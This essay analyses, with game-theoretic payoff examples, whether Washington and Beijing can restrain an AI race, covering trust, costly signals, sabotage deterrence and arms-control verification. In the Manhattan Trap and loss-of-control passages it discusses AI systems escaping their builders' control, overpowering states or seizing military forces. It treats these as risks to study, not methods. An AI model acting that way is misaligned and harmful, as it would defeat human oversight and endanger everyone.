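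The offence-defence balance is less clear. In cyber conflict, a system that finds software flaws helps both owners repair them and attackers exploit them. The owner has the advantage of searching the code before release, but must fix every serious flaw and get users to install the fixes, while an attacker may need only one flaw. The answer to Jervis's question about money probably differs between pieces of software.

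The balance between offence and defence still looks favourable for the survival of both countries. Glaser argues in *Interpreting the Actions of Giants* that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons give both the United States and China a large defensive advantage. An AI lead would overturn this only if it let one side prevent the other from retaliating. As long as neither side can do that, AI belongs in the top right of the table, where rivals have trouble reading each other's intentions but can usually survive misjudging them.

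It could move to the top left, and leaders might act as if it had moved long before it did. If both governments believe that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will win everything, each has a reason to hurry, much like the pressure to mobilise in 1914. Neither has to plan an attack, as long as each thinks being second would be fatal (the −6 in the game, or worse).

Even a modest shift towards offence would hurt both countries. In Bressler and colleagues' formal model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As long as they remain at peace, any increase in offensive advantage makes them worse off, since each has to spend more on deterring the other. Surprisingly, states can do better again when offence has a very large advantage, because wars are then short and the winner has nobody left to arm against. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about this second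 finding, which offers little comfort to two countries with nuclear weapons. But the peacetime finding gives Washington and Beijing a shared reason to keep AI from eroding the defensive advantage they have now.

### Restraint as self-help

Glaser's "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (1994–95) disputes the usual realist view that self-help is a reason to arm. The need for self-help does not determine how a state should protect itself. If a state's build-up frightens its rival into arming too, the state may end up poorer and no safer. In a later essay, Glaser writes that a rational state should consider the full range of means, including arming, holding back to avoid the dangers of the security dilemma, and creating institutions that make cooperation safer. Holding back does not require faith in world government or goodwill towards the rival.

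Glaser argues that whether a state should hold back depends on what it wants, its material position (its power and how easy it is to defend), and what it knows about its rival's motives. Racing is sometimes the least bad choice, but he judges that three of the great arms races were mistakes: Germany's naval race with Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan's with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with multiple warheads from the 1970s. He thinks each of these states made itself less secure and had better alternatives.

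The American case is the closest to AI, because the United States was introducing a new technology that its rival could also build. Multiple warheads let one missile threaten several enemy missiles, which increases the incentive to fire first. A country leading in AI could make a similar mistake by speeding up, if its rival responded by skipping safety tests.

The same logic applies to making a rival less vulnerable. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them early. By the same reasoning, the United States might be safer if Chinese command systems could withstand an AI-assisted intrusion, though few American officials would want to defend this position before Congress.

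Glaser wrote soon after his 2010 book, when he could describe relations between the United States and China as relatively good, though he already thought Taiwan was their most volatile dispute. His argument from geography and nuclear weapons does not depend on good relations, but his argument from what each side knows about the other's motives does, and it must rest on evidence that a hostile state would not supply.

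### Gestures a hostile state would not make

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust with game theory, argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can reassure another through costly signals, meaning gestures that it would hesitate to make if it were untrustworthy. A speech about peace does little to reassure, because a hostile government can give the same speech.

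The gesture also has to hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one, because a large sacrifice alone does not show which kind of state is making it. Suppose a peaceful state has the payoffs in the table and a hostile state values racing alone at 5. Winning the rival's trust raises the peaceful state's payoff from 2 to 4 and the hostile state's from 2 to 5, so the hostile state gains more. If the gesture lowers either state's payoff by 1, both will make it, and the rival learns nothing. If it lowers either state's payoff by 2.5, only the hostile state will make it. If it lowers the peaceful state's payoff by 1 and the hostile state's by 4, the peaceful state makes it and ends up with 3, while the hostile state does not, because it would end up with 1 instead of 2.

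To send a good signal, a state must therefore give up something that is useful mainly for attack. Jervis suggests that a state could show it has no aggressive intent by forgoing research on anti-submarine weapons, which it would need to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. But he recognizes that a peaceful state might refuse, because it needs some of this research to know whether its own submarines are safe and may want anti-submarine forces to protect its shipping.

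A government could make a similar gesture in AI by giving up work on systems that track missile submarines. It could also report the software flaws its AI systems find to the software's makers, so that everyone, including the rival, can fix them. A government planning cyberattacks would lose many of its best tools this way, while one worried about its own networks would lose much less. But the rival sees only the reported flaws and cannot tell how many useful ones the government has kept.

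Other gestures look like weaker evidence of peaceful aims. A hostile government also wants its AI systems to follow instructions, so it may publish safety research without giving up anything it needs. The September 2026 incident channel requires so little of either a peaceful or a hostile government that it is also poor evidence. If the leading country were hostile, it would give up a good deal by pausing its largest training runs. But its rival might wonder whether the pause was voluntary or the developers had merely run short of chips.

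A gesture big enough to convince a suspicious rival may be dangerous if the rival turns out to be hostile. Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into small ones, so that a state loses little if the other side defects. But a hostile state can also take a small step with little risk, so it is less convincing. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War persuaded people partly because they were so large.

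Rivals may be able to cooperate without being convinced of each other's good intentions, however. Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that arms control often becomes possible when a government grows less certain about its opponent's intentions, for instance because the opponent's domestic politics have become volatile. A government that is confident its opponent would cheat signs nothing, but once it begins to doubt this, a deal with close monitoring may be worth the risk. In 1987, a few months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate on arms limits. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably helped the two countries reach agreement.

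Suppose that, in the trust dilemma, monitoring lets a state respond quickly to cheating, so that restraining alone is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, the probability of rival restraint that a state needs before it will restrain itself falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A government that sees a 10% chance of its rival restraining will still refuse a deal, but one that sees a 50% chance will accept a monitored deal that it would have refused without monitoring. It may therefore not be necessary to wait for Washington and Beijing to trust each other before proposing a monitored limit on AI.

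### When aims change

Mearsheimer denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. He adds that even if no rival looks dangerous now, a state can never be certain that this will last. Other states can learn something about a government from a gesture it makes this year, but little about whoever governs in 2040. Jervis had already accepted much of this, including that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors and that new opportunities may tempt a state that used to be content.

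Mearsheimer then uses Glaser's own view of history against him. Defensive realists think great powers have often behaved recklessly, as Imperial Germany and Imperial Japan did when they started wars that ended in their destruction. The first state to take Glaser's advice would live among powers that might be reckless. Those powers would be hard to deter and allies might not arrive in time, so the state would do better to become much stronger than everyone else, and should even consider preventive war against a rising power. Mearsheimer himself thinks states calculate better than this, and is only following Glaser's premise to its conclusion. The argument is weak as advice about China, because nuclear weapons make a preventive war about as reckless as anything it could prevent. It is a stronger argument for refusing to give up a lead in AI.

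The risk that a rival's aims will change matters less if a state would get warning. Jervis points out that an aggressor usually has to build offensive weapons before it can attack, which takes time and is hard to hide. Suppose a gesture has made Washington 95% confident that Beijing is peaceful, but there is a 10% chance that Beijing's aims will change and that it will break out of the cap before anyone can respond. The chance that restraint holds is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. That is well above the 2/3 threshold that applies if restraining alone is worth 0, but just below the 8/9 threshold that applies if it is worth −6. If early warning prevents half of those breakouts from doing harm, the figure rises to about 90%, which is enough in both cases.

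States may get little warning that a rival is breaking an AI agreement. A government that already has the chips and data centres could start a forbidden training run without building anything new. Breaking a limit on data centres would take much longer, because the government would first have to put up buildings and find the electricity. A limit on hardware therefore does more to address Mearsheimer's worry than a promise about how the hardware will be used.

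## Whether a danger to both sides changes the realist prediction

Some dangers from AI would hurt both rivals, whichever was ahead. Terrorists might use a model to design a pandemic, or developers might lose control of a system that then did damage everywhere. Realists can take such dangers seriously, because a state that puts survival first should worry about anything that could destroy it. But the most dangerous systems may also promise the biggest advantage over a rival.

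### How much danger it takes

In the relative-gains example, a deal gives A 5 and B 15. A gives the gap a weight (k) of 2, so it values the deal at −15 and refuses. Now suppose that without a deal there is a probability p of a disaster in which each side loses 200, and that the deal removes this danger. The disaster would not change the gap, because both sides would lose the same amount, so A values having no deal at −200p. This is worse than −15 once p exceeds 7.5%, and A then accepts the deal, as B would have done anyway.

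The threshold is higher if the deal only halves the danger, perhaps because a third country could cause the same disaster. A then compares −15 − 100p with −200p and accepts if p is above 15%. The threshold is also higher if A expects to gain from racing. If racing would win A an average prize of 10, having no deal is worth 10 − 200p, and A accepts a fully effective deal only if p is above 12.5%.

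| | Deal removes the danger | Deal halves the danger |
|---|---|---|
| No prize from racing | 7.5% | 15% |
| Average prize of 10 from racing | 12.5% | 25% |

The size of the prize depends on how likely A thinks it is to win. Suppose A values winning at 40 and losing at −20, including its concern about the gap. At even odds the average is 10, as in the table. If A puts its chances at 80%, the average is 28, and A refuses a fully effective deal unless p is above 21.5%. If A puts them at 20%, the average is −8 and the threshold is only 3.5%. Both governments could believe that they have an 80% chance.

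The arithmetic treats p as known, but in practice each government has its own guess. A might also think that its own laboratories are careful and B's are reckless, and so want B to stop but see little reason to stop itself. Unequal losses would change the result too. If A lost 200 in the disaster and B only 100, B would have less to fear, while A would mind both the loss and falling behind B. If racing offered no prize, A would then accept a fully effective deal at a p of 3.75%.

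The figure of 200 is arbitrary. With a loss of 2,000 and no prize, A would accept at 0.75%. But a government that assigns such a large loss to disaster may assign a similar loss to defeat.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who thinks losing the race would be that bad should also think the race is too dangerous to run. They write about artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Super Intelligence" in the September 2026 documents is a broader term.

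1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
2. States understand this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A state that is about to lose the race therefore has good reason to attack the leader's project, or steal from it, before it is finished.
4. A system that can defeat any army can also destroy the state that built it, if that state loses control of it.
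5. Whoever commands the system can overpower everyone else in the winning country too.
6. So each state is better off if neither builds superintelligence, and will hold back if it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two steps, without defending them, from the argument that the United States should race to build advanced AI, which was gaining influence in 2024. That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Anyone who rejects either step to avoid the later ones also gives up the argument for racing.

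The leader could avoid step 3 if its rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the rival would not be racing. The leader could try to hide the project, but data centres, power use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival could be so close behind that it expected to win, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping pace by stealing the results, but that would give it more reason to attack. This is a serious problem for people who want the United States to win first and then use its lead for safety work, since a comfortable lead would most alarm Beijing.

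Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is (step 4), but they argue that step 1 makes it more likely. If AI improved slowly, other states would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. So a decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.

Katzke and Futerman give illustrative payoffs for step 6. Each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to reverse this last pair. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) This is a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 1/9, compared with 2/3 in the game discussed under distrust. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough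 even if it were far from perfect.

The threshold is low because restraint alone is scored at 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for mutual racing. But step 1 implies that a state that holds back alone is at its rival's mercy. If that outcome is worth −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 86%. If mutual racing is also worth −50, because it ends in war or loss of control, restraint is better however small the chance that the rival also holds back. Katzke and Futerman therefore need to show that mutual racing is nearly as bad as losing, not just that it is terrible.

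### Would superintelligence be decisive?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection by the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's research centre Perry World House, includes conflicting views on several of these steps. It is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, rejects step 1.

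Fearon argues that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence only if it enabled a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal, and the other side could use decoys. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, and a rival could get around it by smuggling small bombs into the country or sending them by sea. Fearon points out that North Korea has 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and a country with AGI would face the same obstacle against a nuclear-armed rival.

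If Fearon is right, Washington and Beijing have much less reason to race, but also less reason to sign a treaty against racing. He expects a different shared danger, which is that AGI will make it easier for individuals and small groups to build biological and chemical weapons. He thinks the two governments could have a common interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On realist grounds, such cooperation should be easier because it shifts little power between the United States and China. In practice it would be difficult, because the same biological knowledge has enormous peaceful uses.

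But governments act on what they believe, and they may believe step 1 even if it is false. In Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can really do. A government that fears a disarming strike might attack a project that could never have produced one. Mueller therefore advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He admits that AI companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

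But he also doubts that step 3 follows even for a government that believes in step 1. The fear of losing gives it a motive to attack, but the threat of retaliation usually makes an attack too risky. Beijing might not even have the motive. It could let the Americans get there first, steal or copy what they built, and aim to put it to use faster. A Chinese government with this plan would want American laboratories intact so that it could place spies in them.

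Many American officials probably do not support the race to superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman argue against. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant view in American politics in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, and they think it could do so without such a race. The two goals may be hard to separate when companies pursue both with the same chips and in the same laboratories. Trump's remark about keeping the American lead fits the dominant view at least as well as it fits support for a race, and a president who holds that view can accept the whole argument against racing to superintelligence without thinking that it applies to him.

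### Do governments believe in the danger?

Even the specialists who advise governments disagree about loss of control. In Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy writer Miles Brundage includes it among the likely crises because developers know how to build smarter systems but not yet how to control them reliably. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI could seize military forces and start wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Officials who read all three could arrive at almost any value of p.

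The September 2026 agreement to discuss the risks and benefits of SI shows that both governments were willing to talk about the danger. It doesn't show that either government thinks the danger is high enough to change its policy, whether that threshold is 7.5% or some other figure.

Belief in the danger may not be enough, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took the risks seriously enough to write safety policies, but Brundage notes that these policies all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if others did so.

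RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports a study finding that the race could play out as a prisoner's dilemma. According to RAND, incentives will favour faster development until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks. This condition is demanding because Washington must believe in the danger, believe that Beijing does too, believe that Beijing knows Washington does, and so on. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds cumulative existential risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. These findings are compatible with Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma model has different payoffs because it describes governments that do not yet share a view of the danger.

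History gives some reason to doubt that great powers will come to share a view of the danger. In a 2023 dissertation on great-power rivalry, the political scientist Nathan Sears found that they have often failed to treat threats to humanity as security threats. He thinks this is awkward for realism. Realists say national survival comes first, and a threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival because no state can outlive humanity.

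Katzke and Futerman reply with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead because 10% is less than 20%, even though it understands the danger to humanity. This is a bad choice for humanity, since most people would survive Chinese dominance.

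In the same example, Washington would prefer to hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%. The example leaves out the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. If going ahead carried a separate 12% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead would be about 21%, and holding back would be slightly better even without an agreement.

Governments have faced a similar choice before. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists went on worrying until the first test in 1945. The United States had pursued the bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

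The danger in step 5, that superintelligence would concentrate power inside the winning country, probably adds the least to a realist argument. Realists usually treat the state as a single actor, which loses nothing when power shifts within it. A president who expected to command the system might even welcome this. The danger would matter more to legislators, generals and voters, who would have good reason to oppose a race even if they expected their country to win.

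### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that step 3 leads to stability. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

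Deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage suits realism better than a treaty does, because each state protects itself and neither has to trust the other's promises. It would become cooperation in Keohane's sense if the two sides agreed on which projects would provoke sabotage and adjusted their plans accordingly, but restraint based only on fear of attack would not qualify.

A threat of sabotage would also make a deal more attractive by reducing the prize each side can expect. If A sees a 60% chance that B will wreck its project, an average prize of 10 shrinks to 4, and the threshold for a fully effective deal falls from 12.5% to 9.5%. An attack might also start a war, which would add to p.

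A threat of sabotage works only if the sabotage would succeed, and American AI would be a difficult target. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that it is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private firms. Physical strikes heavy enough to cripple it would risk a major war. A covert cyberattack is safer for the attacker but usually achieves less. The victim may also be unable to tell who did it, so threats of retaliation do little to prevent such attacks.

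Mueller mentions the idea that the United States could reassure China by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack. He doubts this would be physically or politically easy to arrange. It also conflicts with the usual advice to protect data centres from everyone else. A state that expected to lose the race might willingly lose its own AI industry if it could destroy its rival's, so a threat to respond in kind might not deter it.

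A state considering sabotage has to judge when a rival has come too close, and the evidence will usually be ambiguous. Sarah Kreps, in the paper that opens the collection, thinks this ambiguity is the main danger. In her view, states are most likely to misjudge each other in the long period before AGI arrives, and a faster race in which they could observe each other's progress might be safer than a slow and secret one. Brundage disagrees, because speed leads developers to cut corners.

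The formal model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) only partly supports Kreps. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Public information makes the race safer overall, except when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Katzke and Futerman describe a race close to that exception, so openness could make the race less safe in the case where states most need reassurance.

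### When disaster is worse than defeat

Stafford and colleagues ask what happens if both states agree that a shared disaster would be worse than losing. In their draft model, two states learn about a risky technology at uneven rates. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes deploy a weaker and safer one. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two states. If there is a disaster, both get −1.

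A simplified example shows why such states may still gamble. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 49% chance of losing. When e is 0.1, waiting is worth −0.1 and deploying about −0.16, so it waits. When e is 0.6, the values are −0.6 and about −0.4, so it deploys. It switches when e is about 0.22. If e were 1, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, the laggard would deploy any system that gave it some chance of winning.

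The full model adds the leader's response and the chance that the laggard will catch up. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard far behind tends to wait, since even a reckless attempt would probably fail. The dangerous laggard is hostile and just capable enough to win by cutting corners. If it catches up, it can compete with a safer system, and the overall risk may fall. Greater enmity never makes the race safer, but when enmity is moderate, a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap.

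They also find that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one of them is ahead. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. This is a real objection to sharing small safety improvements between rivals that are still being cautious. It has less force between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying their most powerful systems, so how far it applies to Washington and Beijing depends on how hostile they are to each other.

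### What the leader would have to share

The states in that model make no agreements. In the second draft of *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager look for a self-enforcing agreement. They name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

Two states build up ordinary AI knowledge until one of them reaches "transformative" AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser from then on. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge this will take. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. In the proposed pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The leader keeps its newest work to itself and never shares the discovery that produces transformative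 AI. If either side breaks the pact, the race resumes.

The leader gains a guaranteed victory, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, the two states can avoid a race whenever the gap between them is big enough, because the laggard either accepts the pact or gives up. If ordinary advances are worth more and the stakes of winning are high, the pact may work only when the gap is medium-sized. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather race when it is only one behind, and the leader stops sharing when the laggard is three or more behind because it has little fear of being overtaken.

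Higher stakes can help rivals cooperate. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in this example, the pact failed at every gap, because the leader no longer minded a race enough to give something up to avoid one. This runs against the usual expectation that rivals cooperate only on minor matters.

Sharing technology with the laggard sometimes works better than paying it to stay out of the race, because shared technology keeps the laggard able to threaten to race. If the leader only paid, the gap would keep growing until the laggard could no longer make that threat and the leader had no reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start.

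Under the pact, the United States would give China a steady supply of useful AI knowledge, which is close to what Trump called "giving away secrets". It could do some of this by relaxing export controls. China would have to accept that the United States will reach transformative AI first, and would agree to that only if it thought its own chances were poor and expected to survive an American victory. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which would give a desperate laggard a third choice.

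The two governments would also have to agree on the size of the gap. In the example where a pact works only when the gap is two discoveries, suppose Washington thinks it is three ahead and Beijing thinks it is one behind. Both would refuse the pact, even if the true gap was two and the pact would have suited them both.

Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes survive poor information about compliance. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still comply if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. In each version only one side lacks information, whereas Washington and Beijing would each have reason to doubt what the other reported.

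## Verification: how checking a rival can endanger the state that is checked

If Washington and Beijing would each doubt the other's reports, the obvious remedy is verification, in which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. But governments almost never let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though doing so can prove their compliance to a rival that thinks the worst of them.

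*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections can discourage states from making arms agreements because they expose the inspected state to attack. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle have negotiated the same balance of power for less. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they did not, because inspection can remove that fear. But an inspector who searches a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

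### A floor and a ceiling

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. (They get similar results when both sides can arm.) A offers B better terms in their other disputes for as long as B refrains. Leaving out the discount that they apply to future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a month of secret work produces the new weapon, G is what B gains if it does, k is the cost of the work, S is the reward that A would withdraw, and τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. B loses the reward if it succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, and also if it fails and gets caught.

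Suppose G is 100, k is 1, S is 20 and λ is 10%. B then keeps the deal if τ is at least 39%. If A can reach that level with satellites and spies, without B's help, the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If not, B has to let inspectors in.

But there is also a limit to how much inspection B can safely allow. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much about B's forces that A would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. Any detection rate between 39% and 60% would then work for both sides. If B could arm twice as fast (λ of 20%) and the other numbers stayed the same, the minimum rate would rise to 94%. That is above the 60% limit, so no level of monitoring would meet both requirements and there would be no deal.

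Under anarchy, A cannot commit to not using what it learns, so the ceiling exists even if B has no wish to cheat.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling on monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon in weeks and A would take a year to respond. With near-perfect monitoring, A would find out at once and take the same year to respond as it would without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. On this theory, a faster breakout raises the floor on monitoring but prevents a deal only if inspections also reveal something dangerous, contrary to the common argument that limits on AI are hopeless because a breakout would be too fast.

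### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races by looking at what officials believed about their chances of detecting cheating and about the dangers of inspection.

After the Gulf War, Iraq had strong reasons to cheat. It had possessed chemical and biological weapons, had come close to a nuclear one, and still employed the people who knew how to make them. American intelligence had missed much of this, and some of it came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore needed intrusive inspections, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it for weapons also exposed how he was protected. On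 captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss this danger, and almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such security sites or his palaces. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as proof of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This evidence explains Iraq's behaviour well, but Coe and Vaynman's view that safer inspections would have prevented the war is less certain. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have found another ground for invading.

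Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and American officials thought them "easy to count and difficult to hide", so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since Allied supervisors had already checked Germany's compliance with the Treaty of Versailles to the satisfaction of Britain and France. But Britain refused inspections on its own soil. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought Britain's safety depended on nobody knowing. Ministers particularly feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. In the model, the danger comes from the state doing the monitoring, whereas Britain worried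 about losing a friend's confidence.

In the Cold War case, the United States and the Soviet Union first failed and then managed to agree on inspections for intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the talks of 1980–83 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and factory methods. From 1986 the Americans worked out a narrower plan that would give inspectors access to a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides knew this might miss some cheating, but they signed the treaty in 1987.

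Governments that dislike an agreement can always cite the risk of espionage, so not every such objection is credible. Soviet leaders came to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it does not show that the danger of inspection prevented agreement each time it came up.

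The missile treaty is the most useful of these cases for AI. Between 1983 and 1987 the negotiators changed how much the inspections would reveal, partly by using a better instrument.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so we learn little about whether governments can limit AI by calling it "dual-use." Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two variables in *Dual Use Deception*.

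Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access to verify compliance because they have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, a state can safely allow less access, because an inspector who comes to see one thing will probably see many others. Drones are highly integrated, while nuclear technology, despite its importance, is not, because it has few uses and is kept at separate sites.

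Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of checks | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Many agreements, which states checked by intelligence or by restricted inspections |
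| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, and modern biotechnology and space technology. One agreement, which states could not properly verify |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right the "dead zone". The one agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention.

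Space technology is good evidence because it changed between two efforts at arms control. In the 1960s, satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident of spotting a bomb in orbit. The 1967 treaty that banned such bombs included no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses relied on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. The worsening of relations between the superpowers in 1979 is not enough to explain the failure, because the talks were already in trouble by then and the two governments signed an agreement on missiles (SALT II) that same year.

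Missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for warheads and for space flight, so a proposed freeze on missiles would have required inspections, which the Soviets refused. A few years later, military missiles sat in hardened silos and looked nothing like space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe give this change much of the credit for the agreements of the 1970s, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since better satellite images help more when missiles and space rockets look different.

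### AI and the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the 24 technologies because they left out anything that merely improves other weapons. At the end of the paper, they predict that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, with any signs of their military purpose hidden in the code, and that AI will spread through both the armed forces and the economy. That puts AI in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They suggest that states try to limit how others use AI rather than what AI they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

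"Insurmountable" is too strong a word for a forecast that rests on five cases. The forecast is also only about limits on military AI. A cap on the size of training runs would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the interwar period, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been easier to detect, but each country would have had to give up its lorries. A training cap has a milder form of the same drawback, since each country would give up whatever good the larger models might have done.

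A cap on AI training would only partly solve the verification problem. Inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses of the same chips, and the data centres they inspect would still hold other people's secrets.

### Methods for checking an AI agreement

The most detailed survey of methods comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A state checking such a rule has to establish four things:

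1. The other side has described its declared uses of chips truthfully.
2. Those uses comply with the rule.
3. The declared data centres are not also doing something undeclared.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

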